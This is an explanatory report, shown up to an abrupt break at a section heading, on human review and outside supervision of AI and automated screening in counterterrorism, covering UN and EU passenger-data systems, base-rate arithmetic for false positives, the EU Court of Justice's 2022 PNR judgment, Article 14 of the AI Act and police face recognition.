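# Human Oversight and Public Supervision of AI in Counterterrorism

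## What is AI used for in counterterrorism, and who oversees it?

Counterterrorism is the work that police, border, intelligence and military agencies do to prevent terrorist attacks and to find the people who plan, finance or carry them out. Much of that work involves searching passenger lists, intercepted messages, camera footage and social media posts. Most of this material concerns people who are not under suspicion, and officials call such collections bulk data. Agencies have searched them with software for decades, but the older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. Machine learning systems instead learn patterns from examples, and language models can now summarise documents, translate them and answer questions about them.

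In 2020 researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, consulted security officials, police and outside experts and concluded that AI could find connections across large datasets that human operators would miss. This ability also worries those who oversee the agencies. Computer Weekly noted in 2025 that AI could let an investigation take in far more people than before. It was reporting remarks by Brian Leveson, the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office inspects how public authorities use their surveillance powers.

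People often use the word "oversight" for two separate safeguards. The first is human review, in which a person inside the agency checks an AI output before anyone acts on it. The second is supervision, in which a court, commissioner, inspector, regulator or parliamentary committee outside the agency examines, authorises, corrects or stops its use of AI. An agency can have extensive human review without any outside supervision.

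### The main uses, and how anyone knows about them

The six main known or reported uses of AI in counterterrorism are screening travel data, matching faces, searching and summarising collected data, detecting terrorist content online, scoring individuals for risk and proposing military targets. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

Travel screening has a fairly full public record, partly because the United Nations gives states software for it. Airlines hold two sets of data about each passenger. Advance passenger information identifies the passenger by name, date of birth, citizenship and travel document. The passenger name record comes from the booking and can include contact details, means of payment, baggage and meal preferences, according to *Travellers' surveillance*, an explainer by the London campaign group Privacy International. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism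 (UNOCT) offers governments a program called goTravel that collects and checks both sets. According to UNOCT, seven countries use it in live operations and another 21 are testing it. goTravel automatically compares passengers with watchlists and with targeting rules that staff configure. So far it does not use AI, but AI "might be engineered in the next generation", according to UNOCT's *goTravel FAQ*. Private companies already offer border agencies AI software that builds risk profiles of travellers, as staff of Privacy International and of Statewatch, a European civil liberties group, point out in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* (2026).

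Face matching compares a camera image or photograph with stored images of known people. Interpol, the international police organisation, has its own facial recognition system, and national police forces train in face matching. An officer from Azerbaijan attended one such course in 2024, according to Statewatch.

The evidence that intelligence agencies use AI to search and summarise information comes from the agencies themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (Privacy International, 2026) quotes a 2024 statement in which the then heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described using AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and for picking out key information in "a sea of data". Language models do these jobs well, but the public record does not show which data the models process.

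Responsibility for terrorist content online falls mostly to the platforms that host it. AI helps them take propaganda down quickly, but much of the material is ambiguous. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #68 Countering the use of ICT for terrorist purposes*, Erin Saltman of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, gives the example of a moderator who may have to tell a foreign terrorist fighter from "literally just a man in the back of a Toyota".

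The evidence on scoring individuals is thinner and comes from the press. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported a US programme called "Catch and Revoke", in which officials would use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders and find those who seemed to support Hamas. Flagging some account holders for a closer look effectively gives each one a yes-or-no score, however the software works. The evidence on military targeting also comes from journalists, both for the Israeli systems that proposed targets in Gaza and for the AI that reportedly mapped bombing sites in Caracas before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

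Much of what people believe about how British intelligence agencies use AI is inference. Nobody can use freedom of information law to get documents from the agencies, and for its November 2026 report on them Privacy International relied on limited public information and on "assumptions based on other countries use-cases and AI tool capability". The directors of MI6 and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, have confirmed that their staff use AI to analyse huge amounts of data. *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, a companion article to the report, explains how the group infers the rest. More is known about how police forces use AI, and the group reasons that the intelligence agencies may do something similar on a larger scale. It also draws on what foreign agencies do. It concludes that the UK agencies "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships,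 track and predict movement and identify targets. The inference is reasonable, but a police force's software is weak evidence of what GCHQ uses. Funding is better documented. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund a further £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI, which is evidence of intent more than of any particular use.

A supervisor with legal access can find out which AI tools agencies use. In its 2023/24 work programme, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security proposed a review of the AI tools that the country's agencies use or plan to use. The first report, *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, gathered rules and public information that any outsider could have found. The Inspector-General planned a second report on how the agencies themselves use AI.

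### One flag, from the software to the complaint

A flag is an AI output that marks a person, message or journey for attention. Flags are easiest to follow in passenger screening. This section uses goTravel's procedures as the example, even though its flags currently come from lists and rules rather than AI. UNOCT says it plans to require human operators to vet the results of any algorithm it adds later, too.

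The airline sends its passenger data, sometimes several hours before the flight, and the software checks it against the lists and rules. According to UNOCT, 99% of passengers need no manual check. When something matches, the record goes for human review to an analyst in the Passenger Information Unit, the national office that operates the system. If the match rests on a name and a date of birth, for example, the analyst has to work out whether the passenger is the listed person or a namesake, perhaps by comparing passport numbers or asking for more details from Interpol's databases. If the analyst rejects the match, the passenger boards without hearing of it. If the analyst confirms it, the unit notifies the authority that requested the list entry, usually police, customs or border officers, who decide whether to question the traveller, search the luggage, make an arrest or do nothing.

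A false positive is a flag on someone or something that is not a threat, such as a passenger who shares a suspect's name. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It can be very low even when the software is seldom wrong about any one passenger, because terrorists are rare among travellers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. For example, a tired analyst may confirm the match between the passenger and the suspect even though their passport numbers differ.

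Where the law requires prior authorisation, a court or commissioner must approve the system before the agency switches it on. Otherwise, an inspector reviews the records afterwards. goTravel logs every operator's actions and requires a written justification for each watchlist and targeting rule. With a good enough log, an inspector could see how many flags the analysts rejected, how quickly they confirmed the others, and whether one rule repeatedly causes the same harmless group of people to be stopped. But the log belongs to the state that runs the software. Just Security reports that the UN programme has no human rights monitoring and relies on national systems of redress. In a country without an independent inspector, nobody outside the agency may ever read the log.

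Complaints come last, and people can complain only if they know there is something to complain about. goTravel has a "Public Access Window" through which people can ask the unit to erase their data. But Ben Saul observed in Baroni's interview *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul* (2026) that people often do not know they are being profiled at a border. A traveller whom officers question for twenty minutes may well assume they were chosen by chance. Saul, a law professor at the University of Sydney, is the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. He wants standing institutions, such as an AI regulator or an ombudsperson, with the power, money and expertise to examine secret systems without waiting for a complaint. National security exemptions in AI and data protection laws would leave such institutions with fewer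 rules to enforce.

### When the label is in dispute

Stopping the namesake is a plain mistake, and the agency would agree that it had stopped the wrong person. Politically sensitive cases, where people dispute the label "terrorist" or the person affected is a government critic, a journalist, an activist or a member of a minority, are harder. Even if the software matches the right passenger to the right entry and an analyst carefully confirms the match, the outcome can still be an abuse because the entry should never have existed. An analyst who checks whether the traveller is the person on the list has no reason to ask whether that person belongs there.

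States have no agreed definition of terrorism. According to *Defining terrorism*, a guide for the Inter-Parliamentary Union (Castillo, 2026), the League of Nations put a definition into a convention in 1937, but only the British government of India ratified it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make terrorist acts a serious crime but did not define them, so states wrote their own definitions. Castillo cites Saul's finding that more than a hundred definitions exist across treaties, national laws and academic works. Negotiations on a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism have gone on for over 25 years.

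Beyond the criminal courts, a loose definition of terrorism widens police and intelligence powers, the listing of people and organisations, financial sanctions and immigration measures, as ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026) notes in summarising Saul's work. The national definition also determines whom an AI system built to find terrorists will search for.

Saul published an updated model definition of terrorism on 8 January 2026, which Fuhrer (2026) sets out in *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*. It requires a criminal act that intentionally causes death or serious bodily injury, or takes hostages. Mental harm does not count, nor does property damage unless it is the direct means of killing or injuring someone. The act must be meant to provoke terror in the public, or to unduly compel a government or an international organisation to do something.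 It must also aim to advance a political or ideological purpose. Saul leaves out religious motives because naming them tends to stigmatise believers. He exempts impartial humanitarian work, protest that causes no death or injury, and conduct in armed conflict that complies with the laws of war.

The clause on property matters in practice because British law can treat serious property damage as terrorism when the aim is political. The UK government banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. At a March 2026 press conference recorded by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, Saul said that UK courts had found the ban disproportionate. While such a ban stands, software that screens for supporters of banned organisations will flag the group's members, and those flags will count as correct under the software's criteria.

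When the Human Rights Council debated Saul's proposal on 10 and 11 March 2026, most delegations wanted a precise definition of terrorism but disagreed about what it should contain. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation insisted that it exclude the struggle of people under occupation. Algeria's delegate recalled that others had once called his country's liberation movement terrorist. Several non-governmental organisations doubted that better wording would be enough, since they believed states had built counterterrorism powers to get around due process. Saul advised on Castillo's guide, but its definition differs from his by keeping religious purposes and adding credible threats of violence. Saul told Baroni he expects no great breakthrough in the treaty talks in the short term.

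### How a label crosses borders

When one state labels someone a terrorist on a shared watchlist, other states receive that label too. In December 2017 the Security Council obliged states to "develop watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists" and called on them to share more data, again without an agreed definition of those terms. Statewatch's *Watchlists for the world* describes how states now exchange entries with one another and with Interpol. The United States has dozens of bilateral sharing agreements, and its central database of terrorist identities held about 2.5 million people in 2020, nearly all of them foreigners with little or no right to challenge their entry. Statewatch also collected cases of misuse. India has used its no-fly list to keep Kashmiri journalists from travelling. Niger's military rulers set up a terrorism database in 2024 and then stripped nine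 politicians of the deposed government of their nationality.

An older case that did not involve AI shows most clearly what can happen when one country acts on another's alert. In April 2009, Dutch officers detained Azer Samadov, a refugee from Azerbaijan, because of an Interpol red notice, an alert that someone is wanted for arrest. Interpol's review commission took four years to remove the notice as politically motivated, Statewatch reports. The officers may not have been careless, since they had the right man and the error lay in a decision made in another country. Samadov could at least turn to the commission. When states exchange lists directly, without such a body, they bypass both Interpol's commission and the UN ombudsperson who advises on removing names from the Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list, according to Just Security.

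goTravel can import foreign watchlists and query Interpol's databases, which is why its planned use in Azerbaijan drew criticism. Some of that criticism outran the facts. In January 2022 a UN official helped to cut the ribbon at a new Passenger Information Centre in Baku, and on 10 June UNOCT (2022) signed an agreement with Azerbaijan's customs committee on using travel data to detect terrorists and serious criminals. In November 2023 police boarded a plane that had just landed in Azerbaijan and arrested Sevinc Vagifgizi, editor-in-chief of the investigative outlet Abzas Media, who later received a nine-year sentence. Statewatch wrote, in the research it published in November 2025 as *Networks of (in)security*, that the country had successfully deployed goTravel and that the software may have played a role in her arrest.

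Four months later, however, its own staff and Privacy International's wrote in Just Security that goTravel was still not live in Azerbaijan. A 2023 evaluation had found it only at the "pre-production" stage there, not yet in operational use. So the software contained no AI, was not screening Azerbaijan's passengers, and did not directly enable the jailing of Vagifgizi or of the 300 political activists whom Amnesty International counted. Two other incidents that critics mention happened too early to be connected to the UN agreement. Officers stopped the writer Akram Aylisli from flying to an Italian festival in March 2016, and the arrests of opposition activists whom Germany had deported were in the news by May 2022.

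The remaining criticism concerns the UN's judgement. Its officials gave Azerbaijan legal advice, helped with legislation and attended the opening, which may have lent the government respectability. Statewatch goes further, arguing that this help contributed to the surveillance infrastructure behind the repression. That is harder to show, because Azerbaijan had already bought passenger-processing technology from SITA, an aviation IT company, in 2014, and police who know which flight an editor is on can meet it without profiling software.

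UNOCT defends goTravel by saying that each state controls its own installation and that the software filters out sensitive details, such as meal preferences, and logs every action. National control protects passengers' data from the UN and other states, but it does not protect a journalist from the government that writes the watchlist. Statewatch's *UN travel surveillance system needs pause and urgent review says Special Rapporteur* reports that Saul's predecessor as Special Rapporteur asked for a pause and an urgent review of the programme after finding that the UN had rolled it out without due regard to its own human rights due diligence policy.

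UN members could have taken up the matter in 2026, when they reviewed the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, the General Assembly's shared counterterrorism programme. According to *A House Divided* (Saul, 2026), a United States draft would have kept or expanded the provisions on AI, biometrics, watchlists and passenger data while removing important references to privacy and surveillance. The draft found little support, and members could not agree on a replacement. On 1 July the Assembly voted 141 to 3 to keep the 2023 text, with Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against. The next review is due in 2029.

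## Why does passenger screening raise so many false alarms, and what did the EU's highest court require?

Software that screens air passengers would probably still flag mostly innocent people even if every name on every watchlist belonged to a real terrorist, because the base rate, the share of real threats among everyone screened, is tiny.

### The base rate calculation

Suppose an agency screens 100 million travellers in a year and 1,000 of them are real threats. Its software flags 99% of the threats (the detection rate) and 0.1% of the innocent travellers (the false positive rate). It catches 990 threats and misses ten, but it also flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 innocent travellers. Only 990 of the roughly 101,000 flags are correct, so the precision is just under 1%.

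With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, so *bd* is about 0.00001, while (1 − *b*)*f* is about 0.001, a hundred times larger. Better detection would hardly help, since even software that caught all 1,000 threats would raise the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one innocent traveller in 101,000.

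The other way to improve precision is to screen a group with a higher base rate. Say the agency has good intelligence that 500 of the 1,000 threats will use routes that carry a million passengers a year. If it screens only those routes, the same software produces 495 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 33%, but the agency does not screen the other 500 threats.

A flag with a precision of 1% still has some value. It raises the chance that a given traveller is a threat from one in 100,000 to about one in 102, which is a decent reason to look at a booking record but a very poor one to detain somebody.

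At ten minutes a flag, however, human review of the whole list takes about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for ten full-time analysts. An analyst who gets through 48 flags in an eight-hour day will see a real threat about once every two days, and will have to notice it among a hundred similar-looking records.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Screening software often gives each traveller a score and flags those who score above a threshold chosen by the agency. A higher threshold means fewer flags to review but more missed threats. The table shows this trade-off for the same 100 million travellers. It assumes that the scores of innocent travellers and of threats follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the example's rates of 99% and 0.1%.

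| False positive rate | Threats caught | Threats missed | False flags | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 167,000 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 100,000 | 1% | 17,000 |
| 0.01% | 955 | 45 | 10,000 | 9% | 1,800 |
| 0.001% | 875 | 125 | 1,000 | 47% | 310 |

Moving from the second row to the first catches nine more threats but adds 150,000 hours of review. Moving from the second row to the third saves about 15,000 hours but misses 35 more threats. The best choice depends on how much harm a missed threat does, how much harm false flags do to the people stopped, and what else the analysts could have done with their time, so statistics cannot settle it. An office with only 5,000 hours a year cannot properly operate on the second row. Either flags will pile up unread or analysts will give each one three minutes, and the office will miss some of the 990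 threats that the software caught.

The example also assumes an optimistic level of accuracy. It puts the two curves more than five standard deviations apart, and booking data is unlikely to separate terrorists from tourists that cleanly. If the curves were three standard deviations apart, the agency would miss 536 of the 1,000 threats at the same false positive rate of 0.1%. An agency can't easily find out how far apart its own curves are, because analysts can count the false flags they reject but learn of a missed threat only if the person later does something that comes to police attention.

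### Europe's passenger data system

Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to the Passenger Information Unit of the member state concerned. The directive covers terrorism and serious crimes such as drug and human trafficking. The unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which are combinations of risk indicators. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020), the EU's executive, gave examples of these indicators, such as using a travel agency that traffickers favour, taking a route both longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or packing luggage that does not suit the length of the stay.

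In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units had collected. After human review, the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers to police, customs or other authorities. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%. Analysts therefore rejected about 84% of the flags in 2018 and 81% in 2019.

Two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, relied on the same review. In paragraph 106 of its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), it wrote that "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect, without giving the percentages. Five in six is 83%, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019.

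The 0.11% are passengers who were still flagged after an analyst's check, and the Commission did not report how many of them turned out to be offenders. If all of them were, the system's precision in 2019 was 19%, so that is the highest it could have been. It could still be much higher than the 1% in the worked example, because wanted criminals of all kinds are more common among travellers than terrorists are.

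Even a small percentage of air passengers is a large number of people. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2021), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied the 2019 rates to the 924 million passengers who flew between countries in 2018. It estimated that about 5.45 million people would be flagged, with analysts clearing 4.4 million and passing on one million. This calculation mixes two years, and using the 2018 rates instead would give 2.3 million flagged and about 370,000 passed on. The Commission also warned that coverage varied between countries and that their statistics were not standardised, so these totals indicate little more than the order of magnitude, but both mean millions of flags to check.

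Many of the false matches arise because airlines collect booking data to sell and manage tickets, and a booking does not always include a date of birth. When the software finds a passenger who shares a wanted person's name but whose booking has no birth date, the analyst may be unable to confirm or rule out the match, as the EDPB pointed out.

The two institutions drew opposite conclusions from the same percentages. The Commission took them as evidence that the system is targeted and leaves the vast majority of travellers alone. The EDPB thought the number of people affected was very large compared with the evidence of benefit, which consisted mainly of thirteen short case studies without checkable details. In one, police arrested a fugitive drug offender on arrival. The EDPB objected that the ordinary border check would have identified the fugitive anyway and that the passenger data only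 gave police more time to prepare.

Other cases in the Commission's review are more convincing. In one, the criteria flagged someone who might be travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist organisation. In another, a courier unknown to police matched criteria that analysts had built from earlier arrests, and was found carrying four kilograms of heroin. These cases are good evidence that the method sometimes finds people whom a watchlist would miss, but they don't show how often it does, because nobody published the number of fruitless checks behind each success.

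### What the Court required

The case began in July 2017, when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that put the directive into effect. Belgium allows associations to challenge a law directly, without an affected person as claimant, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. The Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the CJEU, which gave its judgment on 21 June 2022.

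The CJEU upheld the directive but read it much more narrowly than governments had. It accepted that false positives on this scale limit the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but did not find the system unsuitable, because automated screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It said suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human check that follows works properly. The lawfulness of screening hundreds of millions of bookings therefore rests on the analysts in the Passenger Information Units. If they tend to accept flags without properly checking them, a question addressed by the experiments in the next section, the Court's justification no longer holds.

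The Court therefore set rules for human review. An analyst must examine each match individually by "non-automated means". The unit may pass on a match only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion, and it must withhold any result it has reason to believe is discriminatory. Member states must give analysts clear rules and objective criteria, so that analysts in the same unit treat similar passengers alike. According to legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), these rules are meant to keep both false and discriminatory matches from reaching the police. Units must document each review so that others can check it later. If the analyst and the software disagree, the police or customs officers who receive the result must prefer the analyst's conclusion. The Court also required enough staff and resources for the reviews, but it did not set a number of analysts, a minimum time per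 flag or a maximum error rate.

The directive had allowed units to compare passengers with any "relevant databases". The Court limited this to databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert, so units cannot search intelligence agencies' other records for anything that might connect to a passenger. Entries in the permitted databases must rest on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. In principle, this excludes a critic whom a government has listed for political reasons, though the analyst may have no way to tell why someone was listed.

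The Court allowed units to base risk criteria on how people behave when they book and travel. It forbade criteria based on ethnicity, political opinion, religion and similar characteristics, as well as neutrally worded criteria that put a group with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Criteria must also take account of exonerating circumstances. For example, a strange detour might count for less if the booking covers a family with three children. Units must regularly revise their criteria in light of the false positives they have produced. These rules affect *f* in the formula, and even a modest improvement there spares a great many people a false alarm.

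Limiting which flights are screened can raise the base rate. The Court accepted the screening of all passengers who enter or leave the EU, but it was stricter about flights between member states. A government may screen all of those only while it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, only for a limited period, and only if a court or an independent body can review the decision. Otherwise it must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have indications that justify the choice. As in the example of the million passengers, this improves precision if the choice reflects real intelligence, but it leaves the remaining flights unscreened. The ruling also applies to other forms of transport within the EU, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Belgium's law had included international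 high-speed trains and buses. The offences that screening targets must also have at least an indirect link with air travel.

A flagged passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the passenger sues, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software works. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is under threat. The Court took this from its 2013 ruling in *ZZ*. That ruling allows restrictions on the right to a remedy only where they are strictly necessary, as Matevžič (2026) recalls in *Bukla (C-26/25)* when discussing Hungary's secret immigration files.

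### Does the argument against opaque models still hold?

The Court gave two separate arguments against machine learning in the two paragraphs of the judgment that bear most directly on AI. Each argument applies to a somewhat different set of systems.

One argument is based on the word "pre-determined". If software can change its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review, then nobody determined the criteria beforehand. The other argument is that, as the Court observed, it "might be impossible" to understand why a program had flagged someone. In that case, the analyst would have nothing to review, those who monitor the unit could not tell whether the processing was lawful, and the passenger could not show a judge that the result was discriminatory.

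The first argument would rule out a program that rewrote its own rules every night, even if it explained them in plain English. But an agency could train a model on past cases, freeze it, have staff test and approve it, and replace it only with another approved version. Such a model would not change without human intervention, so a government could reasonably claim that the ban on self-learning systems does not cover it. The opacity argument would still apply if the frozen model were a large neural network whose workings nobody could follow. The Court did not address frozen models separately, so whether they are allowed remains arguable.

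Opacity is less of an obstacle than the Court's wording suggests, at least for data as simple as a booking. The directive lists only 19 categories of passenger data. A computer can learn from past cases a short table of points that an analyst can read in full. For example, paying cash might add two points and holding a return ticket might subtract one. For more complicated models, attribution methods estimate how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score, and counterfactual methods look for a small change in the data that would have removed the flag.

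A screening system might flag a woman who flies from Bogotá to Brussels through two other cities on a ticket bought the day before. Attribution might show that the route added most to her score, followed by the late booking. A counterfactual might show that she would not have been flagged on a direct flight. The analyst can then look into the route and the booking, and may find that the direct flights were full and that she was travelling to a funeral.

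Attribution gives the analyst some information about why the model flagged her, but it does not resolve all of the Court's concerns. It only estimates how much each input mattered, and two methods can rank the same inputs differently, so the analyst may be checking a reason that had little effect on the flag. Language models make this worse when they explain their reasons in prose, because the explanation can be fluent and plausible without matching the computation that produced the flag.

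Explaining a score also doesn't by itself justify a suspicion. Learning that the route raised the woman's score tells the analyst something about the model, but the Court requires a reasonable suspicion about *her*. For that, the analyst needs to know why people who take this route deserve a closer look. Discrimination is even harder to detect from one explanation. "Route" sounds neutral, and if the model mostly used it to flag people of one ethnic origin, only a comparison across thousands of passengers, like the audits described in a later section, would reveal this.

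The Court's reasoning is therefore a good argument against a complex model when the agency using it cannot show that the explanations match what the model does. It is not a good argument against all learned models, since some are easier to inspect than a long list of handwritten criteria. Explanations also do not change the base rate, so in the worked example about 99 flags in 100 would still be wrong even if each came with a perfect explanation of how the software produced it.

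### How far member states have complied

The European Commission found in 2020, before the judgment, that every member state's law already required human review of automated matches. States had adopted other safeguards less consistently, and four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. The judgment's limits on flight data required the most widespread change, because all member states but one had told the Commission that they collected data on flights within the EU.

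Governments were reluctant to give that up. In September 2022 the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, wrote that there were "strong operational reasons" to keep covering flights within the EU. According to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, several delegations complained that selecting flights had significant disadvantages, and the presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might still comply with the ruling. That November, members of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee voiced concern that governments were trying to get around it. The Commission replied that governments wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

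Nearly three years after the judgment, the EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some states had begun to adapt but that there was "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the EU. The EDPB's members are the national regulators, who are well placed to know but are also long-standing critics of the system. The statement names no country and gives no count. A version dated July 2026 changes only a footnote, so the finding describes the position in March 2025.

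The statement also sets out how states can comply. A law that keeps every passenger's data for five years, as the directive's text provides, is no longer permissible. After six months, a unit may keep only the records of passengers for whom it has objective material pointing to a link with terrorism or serious crime. A court or an independent authority must approve police requests before stored data is searched, and an "independent officer" inside the agency does not qualify. States should generally reassess their choice of flights at least every six months. A small country with few airports may cover nearly all its flights within the EU, provided it has assessed them individually.

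The EDPB reads the judgment very strictly on one point, holding that the facts behind a risk criterion must be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the software applies the criterion to anyone, not just after an analyst has looked at the result. A criterion that was wrong 99 times in 100 would be unlikely to meet that standard. If national courts agreed, units might have to abandon many of their broader criteria or combine them with other evidence.

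The statement contains much less about AI. None of its six sets of recommendations covers self-learning software, and it mentions the analysts' review criteria only in passing. It shows that states have been slow to change their laws, but not whether any unit uses a learned model or how analysts now decide which flags to reject. It also contains no newer error rates to compare with those from 2018 and 2019.

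EU legislators have set criteria for selecting flights within the EU in Regulation 2025/13, on advance passenger information. The regulation takes precedence over the directive where the two overlap, and the EDPB considers its criteria consistent with the judgment. The European Commission is responsible for monitoring how member states apply the directive. In 2026 its *Passenger name record (PNR)* page described an evaluation of the directive as under way. The national regulators have reserved the right to take their own action against laws that do not comply.

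## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

The CJEU accepted automated passenger screening provided that analysts properly check every match. Many other laws and agencies rely on human review in the same way, often without testing whether it works. In experiments, reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, accept others and sometimes reject good advice. How well they do depends heavily on the conditions they work under.

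### What a reviewer needs

Suppose face recognition software reports that a man entering a railway station is on a terrorist watchlist. The officer who reviews the alert needs information that does not come from the software, such as an identity document or a second photograph. She needs to know when the software tends to fail, for example in poor light. She also needs enough time to compare the evidence, the authority to reject the alert, and some assurance that rejecting it won't end her career if the man turns out to be dangerous.

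Without these conditions, reviewers can sign off on every decision without changing anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees sent them without a proper check.

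The paper traces such failures to mistaken assumptions. One is that a decision is not automated as long as a person makes the final choice. The EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one if that person accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it. Another mistaken assumption is that human review can make up for poor software. Software errors are often too subtle for a busy reviewer to notice, and an organisation that relies on its reviewers may test the software less thoroughly. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they are good evidence of how review fails but not of how often it fails.

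Researchers who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, proposed judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). At a minimum, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting and overriding wrong outputs is harder. The hardest task is to override wrong outputs while accepting right ones, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A counterterrorism agency needs something close to this last standard, because an analyst who rejected every flag would catch all the false positives but miss every terrorist the system had flagged.

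The group also argues that one reviewer cannot do the whole job. Someone who checks flags one at a time may not notice that the software has become less accurate since last year, but a colleague who studies a month of results might. A third person may need to check that the agency follows the law. The framework is a template for organising this work and does not establish whether the reviewers in a particular office catch mistakes.

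### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many police and border systems. (The next section explains which security uses the Act doesn't cover.) Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

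The article doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have or protect reviewers who refuse to follow the system. An officer could have a well-designed override button but only fifteen seconds to decide whether to use it. The duty concerning automation bias is also rather weak, because people can know about a bias and still be affected by it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for instance whether staff have learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe staff using the system for a set period and measure how many wrong outputs they detect and correctly override. An office whose reviewers approve everything could pass the checklist but would fail the second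 test. However, the second test takes time and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear.

The experiment is even harder to run in counterterrorism because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Planted test cases, described in a later section, are one solution.

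### Does a second reviewer help?

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Whether two reviewers judge a match separately makes a large difference. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they judge independently and both must confirm a match, they will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees with it, the figures stay at 20% and 90%.

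Two reviewers will probably make some of the same mistakes even when they work in separate rooms, because both look at the same blurred image and a resemblance that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The EDPS recommends simultaneous, independent assessments where the main concern is that the first opinion will influence the second. Where there is time to deliberate, it considers a sequential check suitable, with the second reviewer confirming or challenging the first one's decision.

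The Act allows EU or national lawmakers to drop the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A police force cannot waive the check on its own authority, but a parliament could waive it for many of the agencies most likely to use face recognition against terrorism. Some exceptions would be reasonable, since officers looking for an armed suspect in a crowd may have only seconds to act. The case for an exception is much weaker when an investigator is searching old footage at a desk and could easily ask a colleague to look.

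### Face recognition on British streets

Thirteen local police forces in the UK use vans with live face recognition, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an operator when it finds a likely match. Auditors from the University of Essex found that operators had wide freedom to decide whether using the technology was proportionate, and that procedures differed between deployments. Sania and colleagues blame this on a lack of specific regulation, which has left the police with a patchwork of recommendations.

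When procedures vary, it is hard to tell how good the operators are. If operators at one location reject 40% of alerts and those at another reject 10%, the cause could be the lighting, the watchlist, the software's threshold or the operators themselves. To find out, a force would have to keep the other conditions fairly constant and record each operator's decision before anyone stopped the person.

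Mistakes are easier to discover in street policing than in most intelligence work, because an identity document will often show within minutes of a stop whether the match was right. The force can therefore learn how many false matches its operators confirm, although officers have to stop innocent people to find out.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

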